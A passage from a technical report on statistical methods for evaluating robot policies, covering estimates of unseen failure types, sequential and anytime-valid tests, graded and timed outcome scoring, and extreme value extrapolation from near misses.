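We can see why by treating each past trial in turn as the next one. Its type would be new only if no other trial had shown it, which is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ trials.

Suppose a team draws 40 disturbances at random from recordings of real use and reproduces each one in a trial. The robot fails in 12 trials. It drops the cup in four, misses its second grasp in three, freezes in two, tips the tray in one, snags a cable in one and grabs the wrong object in one. Three types of failure occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new type is $3/40$, or 7.5%.

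Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods to software testing. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that bombards other software with generated inputs, on an image-processing library. After a day and 125 million inputs, 95 of the paths through the code had occurred only once, which put the chance of a new path at less than one in a million per input. Böhme also used *Chao1*, a formula for the number of types still missing:

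$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408.

Forty robot trials give much less certain estimates. In the example, only freezing occurred twice, so Chao1 suggests about four undiscovered types. If one of the one-off failures had happened twice, the estimate would have dropped to one. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the Good–Turing estimate a worst-case mean squared error of about $0.61/n$. With 40 trials, the 7.5% estimate could therefore have a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the worst case.

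The estimate is also not a safe upper bound. It is slightly too high on average, but in a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026), which reports this simulation, presents the estimate as a conservative upper bound.

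The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures into types. If the team treats all 12 failures in the example as different types, the estimate rises to 30%, and if it groups them all as "failed", the estimate falls to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in text data, where fine categories made nearly every item look new and coarse ones gave a limited total. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it.

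The formula also errs when failures occur together. If a single shove had tipped the tray, snagged the cable and made the robot grab the wrong object, the formula would still count three one-off failure types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the trials that contain at least one such type, which here gives $1/40$, or 2.5%.

All these methods assume that the chance of each type of failure stays the same from trial to trial, and an adaptive tester breaks that assumption. Suppose the tester in the example tries to confirm each of the three one-off failures by repeating it, and reproduces all three. After 43 trials no type has occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new failure is zero, although the robot hasn't changed. A tester who avoids known failures and tries something different every time will produce many one-off types and an estimate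 that is too high.

Software testers have studied this problem with fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. Böhme's first study used such a fuzzer, and the estimates held up fairly well. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk, because a fuzzer that learns becomes more likely to find a given error during a campaign. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop when a campaign orders of magnitude longer was needed. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that estimates of the total number of reachable program elements also tend to be too low, and have planned experiments to measure how much of this comes from adaptation. The effect may fade late in a long campaign, but 40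 trials by a human tester are too few to reach that stage.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to conditions chosen in the same way as those tested. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer would find next, while the same formula applied to user reports describes what users would meet. Li and colleagues' method gives a valid upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure, but it needs trials that are drawn independently from real use or that differ from such draws in a known way. A robot team could meet that requirement by choosing recorded disturbances at random, as in the example. Those trials would probably turn up fewer failures per hour than a free-form attack, so a team that wants both kinds of evidence has to pay for two sets of trials.

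## Can testing stop early without spoiling the result?

A team that pays for trials one at a time will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. It can save many trials, but with an ordinary significance test it also raises the chance of a false positive.

### Checking after every trial

In the earlier example, a team nudged a robot that drops things in 5% of undisturbed trials. Requiring at least four failures in 20 nudges gave a false positive rate of 1.6%.

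Suppose the team recalculates after every nudge and stops at the first result that would have a 5% chance or less if nudging had no effect. It will declare harm if the robot fails on the first nudge, twice in the first 7, three times in the first 16, or four times in 20. Each of these has at most a 5% chance by itself, but because the team checks for all of them, it has a 10.4% chance of declaring harm when nudging has no effect.

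Checking for significance after every trial raises the false positive rate, and the rate keeps rising as the test gets longer. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulates a 1969 calculation in which a fair coin is tested for bias at the 5% level after every toss. The false positive rate is about 10% by 20 tosses, 17% by 50 and 23% by 100. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports 37.6% after 100 looks at simulated exam scores. The rate is lower for counts of successes because they are coarse, so an exact test on a few trials usually has a real false positive rate below 5%. With no limit on the number of trials, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

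People can check results as they arrive and decide whether to keep testing without meaning to cheat. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) quote the lead author of a famous psychology study on "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion, in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and at the time it "seemed like saving money". Robot laboratories also want to save money, and they see every result as it happens.

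Medical researchers who want the option to stop early usually plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The thresholds can also differ between looks. Patra and Jha give the example of one look halfway through at about 0.5% and a final test at about 4.8%. These designs work only if the team keeps to its schedule, so a team that might stop after any trial needs a rule that accounts for a look after every trial.

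### Wald's test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when a test can stop early, the *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose a team would accept a robot that fails in 5% of nudged trials but not one that fails in 20%. If the robot's true failure rate is 20%, the team allows a 5% chance of passing it, which would be a false positive. The team also wants 80% power, meaning that a robot with a 5% failure rate should pass 80% of the time.

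After each trial, the team compares how probable the results so far would be at each of the two rates. A clean trial is $0.95/0.80 = 1.19$ times as likely from the better robot, and a failure is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$ times as likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After $s$ clean trials and $k$ failures, the log ratio is

$$\Lambda = s\ln\frac{0.95}{0.80} + k\ln\frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.172\,s - 1.386\,k.$$

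The team passes the robot if $\Lambda$ reaches $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.773$, rejects it if $\Lambda$ falls to $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.558$, and otherwise runs another trial. The upper limit is the logarithm of 16 because the better robot should pass 80% of the time and the worse one 5%, a ratio of 16. The lower limit is calculated the same way from the rejection rates, which should be 20% for the better robot and 95% for the worse one.

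Seventeen clean trials in a row take the log ratio to 2.92 and end the test. Each failure cancels out about eight clean trials.

| Failures so far | Pass the robot at trial | Reject it if the latest failure came by trial |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 17 | – |
| 1 | 26 | – |
| 2 | 35 | 9 |
| 3 | 44 | 18 |
| 4 | 53 | 27 |

Wald's limits are approximate because the log ratio usually overshoots them. An exact calculation for this example gives a false positive rate of 4.8% and a power of 88%, both better than the team asked for. The test takes 25 trials on average if the true failure rate is 5%, and 13 or 14 if it is 20%. A fixed test with similar error rates takes 37 trials, and the robot passes if it fails at most three of them. At the prices assumed earlier, stopping after 25 trials instead of 37 saves an hour of robot time and about $130, which is small compared with the $840 setup cost.

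The verdict can also be misleading if the true failure rate is neither of the two rates the test compares. A robot that fails 10% of the time will pass the test half the time. Passing is evidence against a 20% failure rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is as low as 5%.

The raw failure rate from a test that stops early is misleading too. If the robot fails on the first and fourth nudges and the test stops there, the observed failure rate is 50%, but the true rate could easily be 20%. A test exaggerates the failure rate if it stops on a bad streak and understates it if it stops on a good one.

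### When both rates are unknown

A team needs exact success rates to calculate Wald's ratio, so it can't calculate the ratio for the usual comparison between two policies whose rates are unknown. Two equally good policies might both succeed 10% of the time or 90% of the time, and the false positive rate has to stay below its limit whatever success rate they share.

Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP for this situation. It works as follows:

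1. The team chooses a false positive rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50. It runs the trials in pairs, one for each policy.
2. After each pair, the team records a *state* of three numbers: the pairs run so far, the old policy's successes and the new policy's successes. The order of the successes is ignored.
3. The 5% is a *risk budget*, spread evenly over the 50 pairs at 0.1 percentage points each. By the tenth pair, for example, the chance of having wrongly declared the new policy better may be at most 1%.
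4. A computer works out how likely each state would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for about 100 possible values of their shared success rate.
5. For each pair in turn, the computer chooses the states in which to stop. It makes this stopping region as large as the risk budget allows at all 100 rates.

The last step is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Let $w_j$ be the probability of stopping in state $j$ after pair $n$. Let $P_{ij}$ be the chance of reaching that state, without having stopped earlier, if both policies have the $i$-th success rate. With $f(m)$ as the budget for pair $m$, the program solves

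$$\max_{w}\ \sum_j w_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}\,w_j \le \sum_{m=1}^{n} f(m)\ \text{ for every } i, \qquad 0 \le w_j \le 1.$$

The solution favours stopping in states that equally good policies would rarely reach, because this uses little of the budget. Suppose the new policy succeeds and the old one fails in each of the first four pairs. Equally good policies would produce this result at most 0.4% of the time (1 in 256). That is about the budget for four pairs, so this start is roughly enough to end the test. A mirror-image region covers the case where the old policy is better.

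The computer does all this before the first trial, so the evaluator only has to look up the current state during testing. If testing reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, the team reports that the data were insufficient to distinguish the policies.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to batches of trials they had already run, to see where it would have stopped. They also simulated each comparison 400 times, using the observed success rates as the true ones. The ranges in the table come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials per policy.

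| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | STEP would have stopped at | Average in simulated repeats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Folding a towel, after shorter and longer training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 | 19–28 |
| Wiping up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 | 14–21 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision | – |
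| The same carrot task, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision | – |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 266 |

The spill comparison is the closest to an adversarial test, because it ran one policy under two conditions. Stopping after 8 to 13 trials per condition was lucky, though, since a test of that gap would take 14 to 21 on average. Early stopping would not make the carrot comparisons quick to decide. If the true rates matched the observed ones, even an ideal test designed with those rates known in advance would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of a decision.

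The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests, though an earlier version reported 40%. Neither figure is a comparison with a fixed number of trials, and the reduction comes from the hard comparisons. Across three simulated tasks, including the cube stacking, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while the two other sequential tests needed 554 and 578. When the gap between policies was large, one of those two tests did about as well as STEP or better, needing 20 trials for the towel task and 7 for the spill task.

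A fixed test could also have been short. By the formula given earlier, 20 trials per policy are enough for 80% power if the success rates are 56% and 92%. But to choose that number, a team would have had to guess the gap before testing, and it would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing it. The main advantage of a sequential test is that it doesn't require this guess.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

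The competing method that did well on large gaps is an *anytime-valid* test. The team doesn't have to set a maximum number of trials in advance, and can stop or continue at any point for any reason, such as a broken gripper or a conference deadline.

Ramdas and colleagues explain these tests as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the *null hypothesis*, the claim under test, at odds that would be fair if it were true. Wald's example already contains such a bet. The null hypothesis is that the robot fails 20% of the time. Each clean trial multiplies the bettor's money by 1.1875, and each failure multiplies it by 0.25. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

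$$0.8 \times 1.1875 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 1,$$

so the bettor gains nothing on average. The money at any point is an *e-value*, and the running record is an *e-process*. The team rejects the null hypothesis if the e-value reaches 20, which here takes 18 clean trials in a row.

The threshold is 20 because a bettor in a fair game has one unit on average, whenever they stop. If more than 5% of bettors could reach 20 units and stop there, the average would be above one. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts, a result called Ville's inequality. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, the e-process they used gave 2.2% false positives.

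The bettor can change the stake after every trial, as long as they set it before seeing the next result. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this to compare two policies, with either success counts or graded scores. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the old and new policies' results in one pair, and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1, the money is multiplied by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

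With a stake of one half, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the money by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail change nothing, as in McNemar's test. Eight pairs favouring the new policy, with none favouring the old, are enough to pass 20. Staking everything would take only five, but a single loss would reduce the money to zero for the rest of the test.

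This flexibility reduces power. McNemar's test would find a significant difference if the two moving-plug policies had disagreed on seven scenes, all in favour of the same one. If the team had committed to half stakes beforehand, the e-value would be $1.5^7 = 17$, just short of 20. However, the team could then run more scenes, and one more in the same policy's favour would take the e-value past 20. Adding scenes after a fixed test would invalidate the result.

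Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, give exact e-values for comparing two success rates and confirm that Fisher's exact test is invalid under optional stopping. In one of their examples, the SWEPIS clinical trial stopped early for harm. Its p-value assumed a sampling plan that the trial hadn't followed, which makes the strength of the evidence hard to judge. With an e-value, the investigators would have had enough evidence to stop at the same point, and could have multiplied that e-value by those from other trials. A robot team that stops because nudges keep damaging the hand faces a similar problem.

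Interval estimates can also be anytime-valid. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each trial, with a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true failure rate. Each interval consists of the rates that the bets have not yet rejected. After three failures in 20 trials, the ordinary 95% interval is 3.2% to 37.9%. A standard confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all failure rates gives 1.4% to 47%, which is wider but remains valid even if the team stopped because of the third failure.

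The same tools can rank several policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives each pairwise comparison a share of the permitted error rate. Once a comparison is decided, its share is divided among the undecided ones, and the next trials go mainly to the policies whose order is still unclear. On real evaluations of four policies, this method took about half as many trials as sequential tests with a Bonferroni correction. Predictions from a video model correlated well with the real results, but they cut the trials needed on a towel-folding task only from 204 to 195. A team could presumably rank ten disturbances of one robot in the same way.

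### Rare failures still take hundreds of trials

Early stopping saves most when failures are common, because a few failures can end the test. Showing that failures are rare depends on clean trials, and each of those adds little information. In Wald's test of 20% against 5%, a clean trial adds 0.172 to the log ratio. In a test of 1% against 0.1%, it adds

$$\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} = 0.00905,$$

about a nineteenth as much. With the same limits as before, the robot needs 307 clean trials to pass. The fixed plan that allows no failures needs 299 to rule out a 1% failure rate, so early stopping saves nothing for a robot that never fails.

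The 307 trials are also slightly too few, because Wald's approximation is less accurate here and the real false positive rate is about 5.5%. Treating the same ratio as a bet and stopping at an e-value of 20 guarantees a rate of at most 5%, but takes 332 clean trials. Betting everything on the robot never failing takes 299, the same number as the fixed plan, but a single failure then loses the whole stake, just as it makes the fixed plan fail.

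The extra clean trials make it possible to continue after a failure, which the fixed plan doesn't allow. In Wald's test, a failure in the first 83 trials ends the test, but a later one adds about 254 clean trials to the number needed.

The average length depends heavily on the robot:

| True failure rate | Average length of Wald's test |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10 trials |
| 1% | about 140 |
| 0.1% | about 335 |

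A fixed test with similar error rates takes 473 trials and allows one failure. The percentage savings for the 1% and 0.1% robots are similar to those in the 20% and 5% example. But passing the 0.1% robot still costs about $4,500 at the earlier prices, while a robot that fails one time in ten is rejected within a morning.

After 300 trials without a failure, a general-purpose confidence sequence with bets spread evenly across possible failure rates has an upper limit of 2.9%, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary two-sided interval. The limit is higher because most of the bets are on failure rates far above what anyone expects from a good robot. A team that cares about rare failures can get a lower limit by concentrating its bets on low rates before testing starts.

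Comparing rare failure rates costs even more, because both conditions need trials. The cube-stacking result also applies here, since STEP treats successes and failures symmetrically. If a robot never fails when left alone and fails in 3% of nudged trials, detecting the difference would take about as many trials as distinguishing success rates of 0% and 3%. At 225 trials per condition, hardware testing would cost about $5,700.

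### What an adapting tester breaks

Wald's test and STEP both assume that the trials in each condition are independent and have the same chance of failure. A tester who learns from each result breaks both assumptions, and early stopping can make the consequences worse. Suppose the tester starts with gentle nudges that make the robot fail 5% of the time, and would discover a twist on the twentieth trial that makes it fail half the time. Wald's test passes the robot after 17 trials without a failure, which has a 42% chance of happening before the tester finds the twist. STEP ignores the order of the results, so ten failures in the last ten of 50 trials count the same as ten spread evenly across all 50.

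Betting tests can allow some adaptation. Ramdas and colleagues point out that each bet only has to be fair, or worse than fair, given everything that has happened so far, so the observations don't have to be independent or identically distributed. If the null hypothesis is that every nudge has at least a 20% chance of causing a failure, whatever came before, the bet in Wald's example meets this condition no matter how the tester chooses the nudges.

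The conclusion is weaker, though. An e-value of 20 would be evidence only that some of the nudges had less than a 20% chance of causing a failure. It would not show that the average chance was below 20%, and it would provide no evidence about the nudge the tester might have tried next. A tester who wanted the robot to pass could reach an e-value of 20 by choosing gentle nudges.

Comparisons are more robust if treatments are assigned at random. A team could write down two similar scenes and a push, then have software randomly choose which scene gets the push. If pushing makes no difference, the robot will do equally well on average with and without it, even if the motors are warming up or the tester is getting stronger. The tester can then invent a new push for the next pair. A high e-value would show that at least some of this tester's pushes were harmful.

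The tester has to make each choice before seeing the results it affects. Turner and colleagues let a team vary the number of trials of each kind from one block to the next, but the team must fix the numbers before each block begins. A tester who sees the robot struggling and adds two more pushes to the current block breaks this rule.

AnyRank uses anytime-valid tests, but Badithela and colleagues state its guarantee only for independent trials from one fixed distribution. It ranks policies by their average performance, and if the conditions keep changing, each policy has no single average to rank it by.

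A tester who places a separate bet on each of ten disturbances and reports only the one that reached 20 still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, even if every bet is valid. Ramdas and colleagues show that the average of several e-values is also an e-value. The tester could therefore average all ten and claim that at least one disturbance does harm if the average reaches 20. If the other nine bets have fallen to zero, the remaining one has to reach 200.

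No sequential test can correct for a trial that the team leaves out after seeing how it ended. If the rules exclude runs in which the object falls off the table, those failures never lower the e-value, so it can rise even though the robot has not become safer.

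## Do graded and timed outcomes yield more per trial?

A sequential test can end early, but pass/fail scoring still records only success or failure for each trial. Snyder and colleagues point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task gets the same score as one that never moves. Pass/fail scoring also leaves out the cause of a failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared six policies, trained on identical data, on a task with a bowl. One policy failed nine times by missing the bowl on its approach, while three others never missed it. Recording such details takes little extra effort once the robot has run, so teams have tried scoring how far the robot got or how long it took.

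### Scoring how far the robot got

A *progress score* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the task the robot completed. The betting test described earlier, which Snyder and colleagues call N-SCORE, can use these scores. It chooses each stake by sorting past scores into bins and estimating which stake would make the bettor's money grow fastest. Badly chosen bins can slow the test down, but they don't raise its false positive rate.

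Snyder and colleagues applied the test to rollouts that the Toyota group had already run on five long hardware tasks, with 50 rollouts per policy. Each rollout had a pass/fail result and a score for the share of subtasks completed, with the subtasks defined before testing. The table shows how many rollouts per policy each test needed to find a pretrained policy better than one trained on a single task.

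| Task | Graded (N-SCORE) | Pass/fail (STEP) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting up breakfast | 12 | 15 |
| Clearing a counter | 16 | 23 |
| Cutting an apple | 29 | no decision |
| Cleaning up litter | 36 | no decision |
| Bike rotor | no decision | no decision |
| **Total for both policies, counting "no decision" as 50 each** | **286** | **376** |

Grading used 24% fewer rollouts than the sequential pass/fail test and 43% fewer than the full fixed-size study of 500. The paper's headline savings of up to 50% and 70% come from simulation, where N-SCORE needed 598 rollouts, STEP 1,280 and the fixed-size study 2,000. The 70% also depends on the size of the fixed study. If the Toyota group had run 100 simulated rollouts per policy instead of 200, the same stopping points would have saved 60%.

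The most striking comparison in the paper needed 18 graded trials per policy instead of about 80 pass/fail ones. Both figures come from the same hardware rollouts in RoboArena, a crowd-sourced evaluation project. However, much of the saving came from measuring something on which the policies differed more. The weakest policy was more than 30 points behind its rivals on progress, but only about 20 points behind one of them on success rate. By the earlier sample-size formula, a 30-point gap needs fewer than half as many trials as a 20-point gap, even if the scores are equally noisy. Across all four policies, the graded test produced a complete ranking in 1,419 rollouts, while STEP used 1,979 and left two policies unseparated.

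Graded scores can also be less noisy. If a score $r$ lies between 0 and 1, then $r^2$ is never larger than $r$, so for a mean score of $\mu$,

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

The variance of a score between 0 and 1 is at most that of a pass/fail result with the same mean, so grading outcomes can reduce the number of trials needed. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 91 trials per group. If trials are graded instead and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, distinguishing averages of 0.5 and 0.7 takes 36 per group.

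The advantage disappears if the policies differ only at the end of the task. Suppose both always complete the first seven of eight equally weighted steps, and one is better at the last. When only the better policy finishes, the scores differ by one eighth, so even a full stake multiplies the money by only 1.125. Reaching the threshold of 20 takes 26 such pairs in a row, compared with five under pass/fail scoring. This can easily happen in an adversarial test, because testers often wait until the robot is about to finish before pushing it.

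### Choosing the points

The weights given to each stage can decide which policy wins. *TF^2-Steering* (2026) runs 20 trials per task and scores each trial by the furthest milestone the robot reached. When wiping a whiteboard, the robot gets 0.2 for grasping the eraser, 0.6 for a first stroke and 1 for a clean board. When transferring liquid with a dropper, it gets 0.8 for the middle milestone. A policy that always reached the middle milestone but never finished would score 60% with the whiteboard weights and 80% with the dropper weights. A rival that finished 70% of its trials and scored zero on the rest would get 70% with either set, so it would win with the whiteboard weights and lose with the dropper weights. Running more trials would make both results look more certain without resolving the contradiction.

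Yakefu and colleagues give up to ten points per rollout and deduct half a point each time the robot retries a stage. The deduction makes sense when nobody interferes. But if a tester moves a cup just before the robot grasps it, the robot should retry, and the deduction would penalise it for recovering.

Task progress is also a poor measure of harm. A robot that completes seven of eight steps and then drops a mug on someone's foot scores 0.875, while one that never moves scores zero but injures no one. A team that cares about injuries still has to count them separately, and grading the task does not reduce the number of injury-free trials needed to show that injuries are rare.

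### Measuring time to success

Arkhangelskiy scores policies by time in the PhAIL benchmark, where a robot moves items between bins. Each item gets a time $T$, measured from the previous successful placement. The cumulative curve $F(t) = P(T \le t)$ gives the share of items the robot places within $t$ seconds. A success rate with a 30-second limit is the curve's value at $t = 30$.

Some items have no measured time. If the robot loses an item outside the workspace, leaves it on the table at the end or triggers a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy sets $T = \infty$, so the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out while the robot is still working, $T$ is *censored*, meaning that only a lower limit is known. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses both kinds of record:

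$$\hat F(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of successes at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of attempts that had neither succeeded nor been censored just before then. Each factor is the estimated chance of getting past that moment without succeeding.

The same method can measure recovery from a disturbance. Suppose a tester moves a cup in eight trials and times how long the robot takes to grasp it again, with a 30-second limit. In one trial the cup falls off the table after 5 seconds, so the tester treats the recovery time as infinite and keeps that trial in the count throughout.

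| Time | What happens | Trials in the count just before | Estimated share recovered |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 6 s | One recovery | 8 | 12.5% |
| 9 s | Two recoveries | 7 | 37.5% |
| 12 s | A camera fault ends one trial | 5 | 37.5% |
| 14 s | One recovery | 4 | 53% |
| 20 s | One recovery | 3 | 69% |
| 30 s | Time limit, with one robot still searching | 2 | 69% |

The team would have reported 63% if it had counted the camera fault as a failure, or 71% if it had excluded that trial. Treating the fallen cup as censored at 5 seconds would be a much worse mistake. It would mean assuming that the robot could still have recovered the cup as often as in the other trials, which would raise the estimate to 81%.

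Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored trials would have continued like the others. That is reasonable when a random camera fault ends a trial, but not when an operator stops a robot because it is failing. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), operators ended failing hardware attempts early, leaving only about two seconds of recording after the failure began. Treating those stops as censored would remove failures from the results, as it did for the cup.

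Timing the eight trials does not make the final recovery rate more precise. The 69% estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, close to that of an ordinary success rate from eight trials. Timing helps more when two policies recover equally often but one recovers faster.

### Comparing whole curves

To compare two policies, Arkhangelskiy uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is the largest vertical gap between their curves:

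$$D = \max_t\,|F_a(t) - F_b(t)|.$$

The benchmark calculates $D$ separately for wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, then averages the four values. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the software pools the two policies' rollouts for each object and repeatedly draws two new groups of the original sizes, with replacement. The p-value is the share of draws whose average gap is at least as large as the observed one. As with Arkhangelskiy's confidence intervals, the software draws whole rollouts, each containing about four placements.

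Arkhangelskiy then took 300 random subsets of the data at each of several sizes. The curve test distinguished the policies GR00T and ACT in at least 80% of subsets with 25 rollouts per policy and object, and OpenPI and ACT with 30. With four objects, that means 100 and 120 rollouts per policy. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% detection for either pair. The curve test distinguished the closest pair, OpenPI and GR00T, in 63% of subsets of 30, and even the full data did not separate them (p = 0.12). Arkhangelskiy predicts that 45 rollouts per object would be enough.

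These detection rates are probably optimistic. The subsets all came from the same 35 or so rollouts per policy and object, so any chance difference between policies in those rollouts counted as real. When Arkhangelskiy checked the test on data with no true difference, it gave false positives 6% of the time on average and 7.8% in the worst case, instead of the intended 5%.

The paper also describes the curve test as roughly 30 times more efficient than pass/fail testing. That ratio relies on the paper's overstated estimate of the number of trials needed to detect a 5-point gap in success rate. It also compares two different quantities, a gap in success rate and a gap between two curves. The results on the same rollouts are better evidence that timing helps.

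A significant $D$ shows that the curves differ, but not which policy is better. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, at 51%, followed by OpenPI at 47% and ACT at 44%. OpenPI had a slightly higher average speed relative to a human operator than the other two. ACT was the most likely to place an item faster than the human, at 13% against about 10% for the others. ACT had more very quick successes but fewer within longer time limits, so its curve crossed the others. A team therefore needs to decide before testing whether it cares more about quick successes or average time.

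Setting failures to infinity also treats different kinds of harm as the same. ACT lost 5.7% of items outside the workspace, the highest share of the four policies, but never needed a safety stop. A fourth policy, SmolVLA, lost 4.9%, and safety stops ended 12.2% of its rollouts. A factory might tolerate a few lost items but not a robot that an operator has to stop that often.

### Counting nudges and finding the breaking point

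An adversarial team can count nudges instead of seconds until the robot drops the cup. Resets take much of the time in a trial, so applying several nudges per reset can produce more data in the same time. If eight trials of up to ten nudges each produce 51 nudges and five drops, the robot fails on about 10% of nudges. At that rate, eight single-nudge trials would have produced fewer than one drop on average. But the 10% applies to a first nudge only if earlier nudges don't loosen the grip. If later nudges are more likely to cause drops, the count measures how well the robot withstands repeated nudging, which may not be what its owner wants to know.

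The tester can also increase the force until the robot fails. *ROBOGATE* (2026) estimates similar breaking points from 20,000 trials, far more than most teams could run on hardware. Success fell to 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.55. It also fell to 50% at an object mass of 0.42 kg, but that interval ran from 0.10 to 0.75 kg because the effect of mass depended heavily on other conditions. A single estimate of the largest shove the robot can withstand would probably be imprecise for the same reason if that limit depends on the cup and the grip.

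Under fixed conditions, though, a few trials can estimate the average breaking point well. If the robot drops the cup at 25 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then 20 trials give a standard error of 1.1 newtons. The chance of a drop at only 10 newtons is still uncertain. It is 0.13% if the breaking points follow a normal distribution and 0.43% if they follow a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Twenty trials can't reliably distinguish the two distributions.

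### From near misses to failures

Road-safety researchers have a similar problem, because crashes are rare and near misses are common. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Researchers can estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most severe near misses and extends it to the point of collision.

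Let $X$ measure how severe an event is, and let $u$ be a high threshold. A theorem stated in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that, under certain conditions, the amounts by which events exceed $u$ approach a *generalized Pareto distribution* as $u$ rises. If failure happens at severity $z$, its probability is then approximately

$$P(X > z) \approx P(X > u)\left[1 + \frac{\gamma\,(z-u)}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\gamma}.$$

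$\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly extreme events become rarer. Very severe events remain fairly likely when $\gamma$ is positive, while severity has a maximum when $\gamma$ is negative. At $\gamma = 0$ the bracketed term becomes $e^{-(z-u)/\sigma}$.

Suppose a team nudges a robot 300 times and measures how far a cup slips in its fingers. The cup would fall if it slipped 20 mm. It never falls, but it slips more than 10 mm in 30 trials, and the fitted scale is 2 mm.

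| Shape $\gamma$ | Estimated chance of a drop per nudge |
|---:|---:|
| −0.2 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.31% |

With only 30 large slips, the standard error of $\gamma$ is about 0.18, so the data could easily fit any row. The robot might never drop the cup, or it might drop it once in about 320 nudges. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the drop rate from the same 300 trials, without using any information about slips.

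The method also assumes that the measurements are independent and come from one fixed distribution, as *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) states when proposing it for robots and other machines. A tester who pushes harder after every success breaks this assumption. The method also requires failures to be more extreme versions of the near misses. If the cup falls because a motor cuts out, a tester could not have predicted the fall from measurements of small slips.

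*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews earlier work on recorded driving and finds that collision estimates depend strongly on which severity measure researchers choose, as well as on settings in the analysis. One severity measure for cars is the "brake threat number", which compares the braking needed to avoid a collision with the braking available. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses it with Volvo field data.

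An extrapolated estimate is hard to check when there are no failures to compare it with. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used data from Waymo's self-driving cars that contained no confirmed crashes, so it tested its model on held-out near misses. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones, which makes it a poor basis for extrapolating to crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) checks its predictions more directly, against actual annual crash counts.

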